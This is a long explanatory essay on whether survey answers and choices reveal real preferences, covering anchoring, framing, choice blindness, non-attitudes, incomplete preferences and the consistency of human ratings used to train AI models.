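*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. On average, the two groups' answers differ by 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the high anchor has about a 72% chance of giving a higher number than a random person who saw the low one. The effect remains large after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. But it is smaller, and perhaps absent, when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake, and both were true of the social security experiment.

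Anchoring is also weaker for prices. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something. The average correlation between anchor and answer was 0.267, compared with about 0.38 for a g of 0.825 with two groups of equal size. In the 23 studies with explicitly random anchors, the correlation was 0.205, so the anchor accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's prices. With anchors that had some connection to the product, such as a price someone else had paid, it was 0.415. Ariely and colleagues had found correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 using social security numbers as anchors, and researchers tended to report smaller effects in later years. Li and colleagues found no clear effect of financial incentives after allowing for other differences between the studies.

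Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, tried to make it obvious that the anchor was irrelevant. Each of their 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Those who rolled high asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low asked for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the asking price by about 2 cents, with a confidence interval from minus 10 to plus 14 cents, which rules out a large effect here but not a small one.

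Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments with real payments. They found anchoring when participants could have thought the number was informative, but not when it was plainly random. Social security numbers fall in between. In one earlier experiment, about a third of the participants said they had considered theirs informative. On this view, people who follow an anchor mistakenly treat a meaningless number as a clue to what the product is worth. However, only two papers in the review used transparently random anchors, and one of those was by Ioannidis and colleagues.

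Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, disagree. They repeated the social security experiment in classrooms and a laboratory, using both social security numbers and random numbers. They found anchoring in every version, and the differences in procedure did not explain why an earlier replication by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis had failed. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that Yoon and colleagues told participants the price was random without explaining how they had generated it, so participants could still suspect a link to the real price.

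The threefold differences in the social security experiment are probably not typical. But a result that depends on the number looking informative still matters for surveys, because the numbers in surveys usually look informative. If the city asks residents whether they would pay $200 a year for rehabilitation programmes, most will assume that someone had a reason for choosing $200. They may be right, in which case it is sensible for them to take the figure into account.

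### Saving 200 people or letting 400 die

The wording of a question can also influence answers, even when it contains no extra number. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that an unusual disease would kill 600 Americans unless the government acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

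Saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same two programmes. Support for the certain option fell from 72% to 22% because the wording changed the starting point from which people measured the outcomes. The word "saved" encourages people to compare the outcomes with everyone dying and see survivors as a gain, while "die" encourages them to compare the outcomes with everyone living and see deaths as a loss. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by proposing that each additional life gained or lost from the starting point makes less difference than the one before.

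To see how this reverses the choice, suppose the value of saving n people is the square root of n. Saving 200 for certain then has a value of 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 8.2, so the certain option is better. If the outcomes are described as deaths, the value of n deaths is minus the square root of n. Losing 400 for certain then has a value of −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a value of −16.3, so the gamble is better. Any curve that flattens in this way gives the same two choices.

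The psychologist David Mandel objected in 2014 that the two descriptions may not convey the same information. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, with the fate of the other 400 left open. In his experiments, the framing effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". If he is right, some people who seem to contradict themselves are answering two different questions, and both answers may reflect their values.

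For people who do read the descriptions as equivalent, there is no obvious way to recover a true answer. Averaging the two groups gives 47% support for the certain programme, but only if each wording gets equal weight. A third wording that stated both the deaths and the survivors might give another result. Economists who want to correct choices for framing have to decide which wording to trust.

### When a shortcut is a mistake

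Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out that a rough method of pricing bets saves effort and may lead to results almost as good as an exact one, as long as nobody sets out to exploit it. An answer that comes from a shortcut is therefore not necessarily an error.

After the experiment with real money, they also interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter told the other five how someone could keep taking money from them indefinitely. Suppose a student values the big-prize bet at $7 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe one. The experimenter sells him the big-prize bet for $7, lets him swap it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $4. The student is $3 poorer, owns nothing, and should be willing to start again. Three more students changed their answers when they heard this.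 The last two kept theirs and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

One possible test of whether an answer is a mistake is whether the person gives it up once they understand where it came from. Most of the reversals were mistakes by that test, but the experimenter became more insistent with students who held out, and some of them may have given way to pressure instead of to the argument. Changing an answer also does not show which of the two was wrong, because a student can restore consistency either by lowering a price or by switching a choice.

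### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

The test is harder to apply when people defend the pattern as a moral principle. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but kill some children. Many participants refused a vaccine whose risk was well below 10 in 10,000. If the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000, refusing it doubles a child's risk of death. Baron calls this omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from action as worse than equal or greater harm from inaction, and regards it as a mistake.

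Many philosophers think the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters morally. Most people believe a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, although five deaths are worse than one. This belief would be hard to explain if killing were no worse than letting die. Someone who says the surgeon must not kill may be stating a value that she would keep after any amount of reflection.

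James Rachels used a pair of cases in 1975 to argue that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom with the same plan, sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, even though he did nothing. Shelly Kagan later objected to arguments of this form because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still matter in another, since its importance may depend on the other circumstances.

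In 1998, Tamara Horowitz connected the dispute to framing. She suggested that people object to killing because they take the victim's being alive as the starting point and so see his death as a loss. When they fail to rescue someone who is already drowning, on her account, they take his death as the starting point and see a rescue as a gain. If the moral intuition arises only because losses feel larger than gains, it has the same source as the answers to the disease problem and no more authority. Frances Kamm replied that the difference between losing and failing to gain cannot be what separates harming from not helping, because a person whom nobody rescues also loses his life.

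Kamm's reply shows that the principle is more than a framing effect, but it doesn't show that every answer consistent with the principle comes from it. The principle fits the vaccine case poorly, because the objection to the surgeon is that he sacrifices one person to benefit others, whereas a parent who vaccinates a child replaces a larger risk to that child with a smaller one. A parent who refuses on the ground that killing is worse than letting die must explain why the child should bear the extra risk. A government's choice is closer to the surgeon's, because the vaccine may kill children whom the disease would not have killed.

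So the same tendency can be a principle in one case and an error in another, and one person's refusals could include both. Suppose a program learned values from people's answers to the sacrificial dilemmas in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. The program would recommend killing one person to save five if its designers treated reluctance to cause a death as a bias and corrected the answers for it, but would recommend the opposite from the same data if they treated that reluctance as a value.

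### Risk or complexity

Attitudes to risk raise a similar question without the moral dispute. People pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts patterns like these, and dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have found them, according to the research blog Data Colada. An adviser who wants to respect people's values should respect these patterns if they are tastes, but might do better to ignore them if they are errors.

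Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for the same patterns where there was no risk. He asked people to value both lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25 for sure, so anyone who values it at $4 instead of $2.50 has made an arithmetical error, whatever their attitude to risk. Participants valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries, and the patterns were often equally strong. They even behaved as if they were averse to losses when they could not lose anything. Those who showed these patterns with mirrors also tended to show them with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of valuing something described in separate parts.

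Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed his data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. By their count, 75% of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and the similar valuations of lotteries and mirrors came from this group. They also valued plainly worse options above better ones 5 to 10 times as often as participants in previous studies. The remaining 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly.

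Confusion could produce the pattern because answers fall within a fixed range. Suppose that 80% of people value the $2.50 mirror correctly and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The average is $4.50, which looks like a taste for long shots. For the mirror of a 90% chance, worth $22.50, the average is $20.50, which looks like caution. Nobody in this example has either attitude. The random errors don't cancel out because each right answer is near one end of the range, which leaves more room for error on the other side.

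Oprea replies that his critics relied too much on the median, the middle answer, which can be correct even if many answers are not. Looking at the full range of answers, he finds that participants who passed the comprehension questions look much like everyone else, and that their errors lean in the direction prospect theory predicts. He also thinks the critics exaggerate how confused people were.

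Even if he is right, error may not fully explain attitudes to risk. A person can be bad at working out 10% of $25 and also enjoy a long shot. To separate the two, researchers could teach people to value mirrors correctly and then see which of their lottery prices change. Until someone does this, an adviser whose client overpays for a lottery ticket should be reluctant to conclude either that she likes the gamble or that she misjudged it.

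### How people simplify the choice between patients

Asking people for their reasons can help distinguish a principle from a shortcut. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Each participant explained three choices between patients. Two of these choices came from the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people had often changed their answers.

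The participants simplified in several ways. Many ignored small differences between patients, such as a two-year difference in time on the waiting list. Some considered only whether a feature was present, so one dependant counted the same as two. When features favoured different patients, eight participants decided on the basis of a single feature, while four gave each patient points and compared the totals.

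Participants made the same simplification for different reasons. One who counted one dependant the same as two said that the suffering was enormous in both cases, and reported not knowing how to weigh one against the other. That is at least partly a moral view about the loss of a parent. Another chose the patient who would gain more years of life, but described this as a way out of indecision. If both had only ticked a box, a researcher could have read each choice as a firm judgement about which feature matters most.

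These simplifications can cause errors in a model that assumes a different way of deciding. Many models multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Someone might give a patient 6 points for having any dependants at all. A model fitted only to her choices between patients with no dependants and patients with three will assign 2 points per dependant. It will then predict that she favours a patient with three dependants over a patient with one by 4 points, when she gives both patients 6. More comparisons of the same kind will increase the model's confidence in the 2 points. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that do not fit a fixed weight per unit.

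Their explanations are limited evidence, since people may invent reasons for a choice after making it. Most participants said that weighing features and comparing totals came close to what they did, but they could rank the features only roughly and could not give exact weights. The interviews changed some participants' views. One had said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, but then started to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Two others changed their minds about whether dependants were relevant when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and some said they might have chosen differently if they had known more about the patients.

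## Questions on which a person has no settled preference

A resident with no settled preference about sentencing may have no opinion and tick a box just to finish the form. Psychologists call this kind of answer a non-attitude. She may instead form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is called a constructed preference. Or she may have thought about the question for years and concluded that she can't rank the options. The city should ignore a guess, but a considered inability to choose reflects what she values.

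### Voters without opinions

In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions roughly every two years. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Judging by roll-call votes, he thought about 18 congressmen in 20 would have stayed on the same side.

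Converse found that the voters' first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If their opinions had drifted, the changes should have added up over time, so that answers given four years apart resembled each other less than answers given two years apart.

To explain this, Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers as if flipping a coin. If s is the share with an opinion, the share taking the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this to 13 in 20 gives an s of 30%, so about 70% of the public would have been guessing on a typical question. The model fitted almost perfectly on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted the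 other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group who really had changed their minds.

People who guess are hard to identify, because one in four of those choosing at random between two answers will give the same answer in three interviews. If 20% of people have an opinion and the rest guess, about 40% will look consistent over three interviews, and half of those will be guessing.

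In 1975 Christopher Achen argued instead, from the same interviews, that most voters had stable positions and that vague questions made their answers vary. This also fits the figure of 13 in 20. If everyone has a view and each answer matches it 77% of the time, 65% of people will take the same side twice. If we count only the sides people take, a third interview can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that 47.5% will take the same side all three times. After a fourth, the predictions would still be close, at 39% on the earlier account and 36% on Achen's.

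Converse also found that people who had brought up a subject such as race policy unprompted gave much steadier answers to the questions about it, so the wording can't have been hopeless. Achen found that well-informed and interested people had nearly as much trouble with the questions as everyone else. Both findings could be right, because a person can follow politics closely and still have no view on foreign aid. Converse thought that different controversies engaged different people.

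Later panels have not settled the matter. Kiley (2021) used interviews from 2006 to 2014 to compare a model in which people return to a settled baseline with one in which their changes last. In a version published with Stephen Vaisey in 2020, the baseline model fit most questions better. That counts against lasting changes of mind, but the baseline model would also fit someone who guesses every time, with a 50% chance of giving either of two answers.

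More direct evidence comes from questions about things that do not exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported asking people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which the researchers had made up. About a third offered an opinion. Although these people had no existing opinion about the Act, some seem to have formed one by guessing what such a law would do and drawing on how much they trusted the government, rather than answering at random.

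### Preferences constructed while answering

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that when options are complex and perhaps unfamiliar, like jobs or surgical treatments, people build a preference using whatever method the question encourages, rather than looking it up on a "master list". He borrows a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks research on choice fits the third umpire's view best.

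His evidence includes the reversals between choosing bets and pricing them, and a road safety problem that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic published in 1988. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 at $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% picked X. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote $30 million for the cost of X must think $55 million is too much, and so prefers Y. The answers implied that only 4% preferred X.

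Slovic favours the explanation that people look for a reason when they choose, and saving more lives is an excellent one. Filling in a number makes them work out how much money they would trade for how many lives, and then $43 million for 70 lives apparently looks expensive. The effect appears even between options that people have declared equal. In an earlier experiment, Slovic had participants adjust pairs of options until they were equally attractive and then choose between them. They tended to choose the option that was better on the more important feature.

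A constructed preference differs from a guess because it reflects something the person cares about. People who choose X, the expensive programme, care about saving lives, and people whose numbers favour Y care about what else the money could do. Many of them presumably care about both and have never decided how much of one they would give up for the other, which is close to what Armstrong calls underdefined values. A government could truthfully report that two-thirds of the public want the expensive programme or that almost nobody does, depending on whether it asked people to choose or to give numbers.

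Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded in 1993 that people who design surveys about the value of something like a wetland should see themselves as architects helping to build an answer, not archaeologists uncovering one. They recommended taking respondents through the separate things at stake and then combining them. This should make the answer easier to defend, though whoever lists these things also influences the answer. Slovic reports a similar worry about medicine from the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't simply inform them and step back, because the explanation is already part of how they decide.

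### Defending an answer one did not give

If people build preferences as they answer, they might also build reasons for answers they never gave. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, or on some trials secretly the rejected one, and asked for the reason. People missed 87% of the swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of explanations for swapped and genuine choices have found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

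Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. Participants marked how far they agreed with statements on a paper survey and then went over their answers with the experimenter. By then, a hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the statements, so that the participant's original marks now expressed the opposite views. Sixty-nine percent of participants failed to notice at least one of the two changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

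During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) altered people's answers on the issues that divided the two coalitions so that, overall, the answers favored the other coalition. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and some changed how they intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such change in voting intentions in Argentina.

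People who miss a swap may still have had a preference. They may have forgotten which number they circled, or trusted the paper in front of them over their memory. In the Argentine experiment, even people who noticed nothing were less confident about the altered answers than about their own, so some of their original view had survived.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar sign among people doing the kind of work that RLHF depends on. Fifty participants repeatedly picked the better of two chatbot replies. In 200 cases they were then shown the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 9% of these swaps. Yet some who noticed nothing gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen. They apparently remembered what they had liked, but not well enough to see that the reply now in front of them lacked it.

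These experiments are better evidence about explanations than about preferences. If a person can explain a choice she didn't make as fluently as one she did, the reasons that Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect may also be made up.

### Testing the ratings that train AI models

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI developers have worked hard to combine people's ratings but have done very little to check whether those ratings express preferences. They sort ratings into four groups. Non-attitudes carry no information about values. Constructed preferences carry some, but depend on what the rater had in mind at the time. Measurement artifacts arise when the task fails, such as when a rater misreads the scale. Genuine preferences reflect what the rater values, even if her view is not yet fully formed.

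They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies. They found 136 pairs in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to what looked like nearly the same exchange. Most of these turned out to involve different replies or different models, and a rater may have good reason to score those differently. That left 44 pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them by hand:

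| Category | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 1 |

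We can't estimate from the table how common non-attitudes are, because it leaves out everyone who gave consistent scores. The classifications also depend on judgement. The researchers classified all 18 cases about greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they had decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such things. But a rater might have one. PRISM participants often saw several replies to their opening message side by side, so a rater could reasonably give a plain "Hi there!" 100 next to clumsy replies and 50 next to warmer ones. The researchers accept that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude can look just like an unstable constructed preference.

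### Sensitivity to the wording of harmful requests

In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered the same except for wording. In 70.8% of cases a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

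The 16.7% comes from only three pairs, and the results varied widely among them. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24.2% of cases for the reactor pair, 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. In the software pair, one version includes an assurance that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses and the other includes a request for "detailed steps", so a careful rater could think the second more dangerous.

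In four other pairs, the researcher thought one request was plainly worse than the other. In 7.9% of cases, raters scored the worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version in which the children injure the cat over several days. Those scores are hard to explain by any value the rater might hold.

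### Do inconsistent raters lower the average?

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged content about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. If their inconsistency were only random scatter, the two averages would be about the same.

This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, without repeated or reworded questions. For each person and each harm theme, such as self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of her ratings within the theme by the average variance of equally large random batches of her ratings. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict her scores. But requests within a theme are not equally harmful. Someone who gives 20 to a question about keeping a relative safe and 100 to a question about methods gets a much higher ratio than someone who gives 90 to everything about self-harm, whose ratio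 is 0, yet she may be the more careful rater. People who see degrees of harm will also tend to have lower averages than people who treat a whole theme as dangerous, which could account for part of the 13 points.

The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips come to about 11%. The published figure is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150 (18.7%), but the paper doesn't explain how the numbers are related.

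Even 11% would matter to a developer, but the figure does not show which verdicts are right. Removing the less consistent raters cleans the data if they are guessing, but discards a point of view if they are more tolerant or draw finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

They also answer several objections, including that inattention explains all of the inconsistency. They reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content and wording of the requests. Inattention could still explain inconsistent scores for greetings, since an otherwise attentive person may well stop concentrating when asked to score "Hello".

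A more technical objection is that better statistical models of noise could handle these problems, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist and are sometimes appropriate. If someone prefers reply A in 75% of contexts, a model can reasonably treat that as a weak preference. But a single noise setting can't distinguish a person whose answers contain no information from one whose answers are informative as long as the wording stays the same. A developer should discard the first person's answers and ask the second person better questions.

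They answer the complaint that checks are expensive by noting that a developer paying $5,000 for 10,000 ratings could repeat 5% of them for another $250. Repeating ratings would expose many guessers, but it would miss another problem they raise. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can answer consistently, and the developer will mistake their disagreement about a word for a disagreement about values.

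### Two careers and a small raise

A person can also think a question through, understand every word, and still be unable to rank the options. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Preferences are incomplete if neither is true for some pair.

Indifference and incompleteness both leave her without a favourite, but a standard argument in philosophy, the small-improvement argument, separates them. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to be a teacher or a carpenter. She has tried both, knows the pay and the hours, and thinks neither career better for her. Then the school offers another $500 a year. She prefers teaching with the raise to teaching without it, but the raise doesn't settle her choice between teaching and carpentry. If the careers had been exactly equal, it would have. Call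 teaching A, carpentry B, and teaching with the raise A+:

- She prefers A+ to A.
- If A and B were equal, she would therefore prefer A+ to B.
- She does not prefer A+ to B, so A and B were not equal.

One objection to the argument is that indifference doesn't always carry over from one comparison to the next. R. Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956 that a coffee drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar will be indifferent between neighboring cups in a long row, each a grain sweeter than the one before, yet clearly prefer one of the two end cups to the other. The raise differs from the grain of sugar because she notices it and wants it. But she may be unable to detect so small an advantage when she compares two lives as unlike as a teacher's and a carpenter's.

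That suggests that she ranks the careers but doesn't know her own ranking, as philosophers who think all values comparable, such as Donald Regan, might say. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, either career is equally likely to be better for her, and the difference between them has a standard deviation worth $10,000 a year. A $500 raise for teaching then lifts the chance that teaching is better for her from 50% to 52%. She should lean very slightly towards teaching, but it wouldn't be surprising if she still felt stuck. Ruth Chang objects that some comparisons leave little room for ignorance. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the coffee is slightly more fragrant. It would be odd to tell her that she is mistaken about which tastes better to her.

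If she isn't ignorant, the careers may be incomparable. Joseph Raz defended this view in 1986 and argued that the mark of incomparability is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. On his account, there is no ranking of the careers for her to discover.

Chang thinks that such options can be compared. In her example, Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad painter she calls Talentlessi. She imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the one before, that runs from Talentlessi to one as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny improvement could turn a pair that can be compared into one that can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared. Since neither was more creative and the small-improvement argument rules out equality, she concludes that they must be related in a fourth way, which she calls parity. Her argument looks a lot like the old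 puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does.

John Broome argued in 1997 that the trouble comes from the vagueness of "better than", which has borderline cases just as "bald" does. If we raise the teacher's salary gradually from zero, carpentry is better at low salaries and teaching at high ones. In between, it is neither true nor false that teaching is better. Broome also argues against incomparability. Suppose there were a middle range of salaries at which it was false that either career was better. The edges of this range would surely be blurred, so at slightly higher salaries it would still be false that carpentry was better, but neither true nor false that teaching was. Broome thinks this is impossible, because if there is something to be said for the claim that teaching is better and nothing for the claim that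 carpentry is, then teaching is better. A range of true incomparability would therefore need sharp edges. Critics such as Erik Carlson reject the principle behind this inference.

Against the vagueness view, Chang argues that we are content to settle a borderline case of baldness by tossing a coin, but someone who chose a career that way would feel she had left something unresolved. This seems true of careers, but the feeling may only reflect how much is at stake.

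If the woman doesn't know how she ranks the two careers, an adviser could suggest a trial year in each job, which might reveal her ranking. If the careers are on a par, more information won't help, but Chang thinks the woman can give herself a reason to choose one by committing to it.

An observer who sees only her choices could badly misjudge her preferences on any reading that leaves her without a ranking. Suppose she turns down the better-paid teaching job for carpentry, and the school then offers her the old salary. She may refuse because accepting would leave her $500 worse off than if she had taken the earlier offer. The observer will conclude that she prefers carpentry to teaching, though she refused only because of that earlier offer.

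### What people do when they need not choose

Experimenters can learn more about unsettled preferences if they let people postpone a choice. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine a one-day sale of CD players. When the shop offered only a popular Sony at a low price, 34% said they would wait and learn more. When it also offered a better player at a higher but still attractive price, 46% said they would wait. When the second player was clearly inferior, only 24% did. More students waited when there were two good options because the two were hard to compare. Without the option to wait, those extra students would have been counted as buyers.

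Waiting costs nothing in an imaginary shop, so some students who chose to wait may have been indifferent between the options. In 2006, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer addressed this by charging people a small amount to postpone a choice involving lotteries. Someone who values two options equally has no reason to pay for a delay. Enough participants paid for the researchers to conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete, although someone who has a ranking and hopes to discover it could also have reason to pay.

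People may also want their choice to be random. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) repeated questions several times in a row and told participants they were doing so. A large majority still gave different answers to some questions, and some paid for a coin flip when the experimenters offered one. Participants can't have forgotten their last answer, and few can have changed their minds within a minute. Some of the inconsistency that a logistic choice model treats as error may therefore be deliberate.

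Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say that they could not rank two gambles. To give people a reason to answer honestly, they estimated each person's preferences from the answers and used the estimates to decide which gambles to pay out. About 40% of participants said they could not rank some pairs, though they did not say so often. This was about as common when people knew the exact odds as when they did not, so it seems to come more from imprecise tastes than from uncertainty about the gambles. Participants contradicted themselves more when the researchers made them choose.

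Duncan McElfresh and colleagues (2021) studied a moral choice between two kidney patients and let people flip a coin instead of choosing. They compared several accounts of when people would do this, including when the patients are nearly equal and when each has a strong claim of a different kind. Forcing people to pick a patient hides the difference between these cases, but a hospital might want to treat them differently, perhaps with a lottery for nearly equal patients and a discussion among doctors for conflicting claims.

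The missing option can even determine which side appears to have a majority. Suppose 40% of the city's residents want longer sentences, 30% want rehabilitation, and 30% can't rank the two. If the last group splits evenly between the two boxes, the city will report a 55% majority for longer sentences. If a sympathetic photograph at the top of the form leads four in five of them to tick "rehabilitation", the city will report a 54% majority for rehabilitation, even though nobody with a settled view has changed it.

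## False and missing information

A resident can have a settled preference and report it accurately, and the city can still learn the wrong thing from her answer, because she may be mistaken about what longer sentences or rehabilitation would do. Decision theorists have a standard way to write down how beliefs and values combine in a choice. They list the possible outcomes of a policy, multiply the value of each outcome by the probability that the policy leads to it, and add up the results:

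worth of a policy = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

### Same values, opposite choices

Imagine three residents, Ana, Ben and Dora. Ana and Ben care only about whether offenders reoffend after release. Both assign −100 to an offender who reoffends and 0 to one who doesn't, and both believe that 50% reoffend after a longer sentence. Ana thinks rehabilitation would lower this rate to 35%. Ben has heard that offenders teach each other new ways to commit crimes in group sessions, so he thinks rehabilitation would raise the rate to 55%. Dora agrees with Ana about the figures, but she also believes that offenders deserve a long sentence, and adds 20 points when they serve one.

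| | Worth of longer sentences | Worth of rehabilitation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 × −100 = −50 | 0.35 × −100 = −35 | rehabilitation |
| Ben | 0.50 × −100 = −50 | 0.55 × −100 = −55 | longer sentences |
| Dora | 0.50 × −100 + 20 = −30 | 0.35 × −100 = −35 | longer sentences |

Ben wants the same thing as Ana, but he ticks the same box as Dora, who wants something different. If the city convinced all three that the true figure was 35%, Ben would switch to rehabilitation. Dora would not, because she would give up the punishment she values only if rehabilitation brought reoffending below 30%.

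Ben may be hard to convince. Suppose his new estimate is a weighted average of his own figure and the city's. If he gives them equal weight, his estimate will be 45% and he will switch. If he gives the city's figure a weight of only one fifth, his estimate will be 51% and he will keep his answer, even though he has learned something and cares only about reoffending. A resident who has never thought about reoffending would probably be easier to convince, because she has no figure of her own. Both would get the question wrong in a quiz, so a researcher who wants to distinguish missing information from false information also has to ask people how sure they are.

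### Why choices do not reveal beliefs and values separately

The city might hope to work out people's beliefs and values from their choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to do this with bets. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this assumes $100 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

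Robert Aumann, an economist, challenged the assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage. He described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation, which he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving. The man would rather bet on her survival than on her death, because he would have little use for the money without her. Suppose each bet pays $100, which is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.5 if she dies. The bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival, because he values one bet twice as much as the other. The observer could not discover the mistake by offering him more bets, because a man who gave her a two-thirds chance and valued money equally in both cases would make the same choices.

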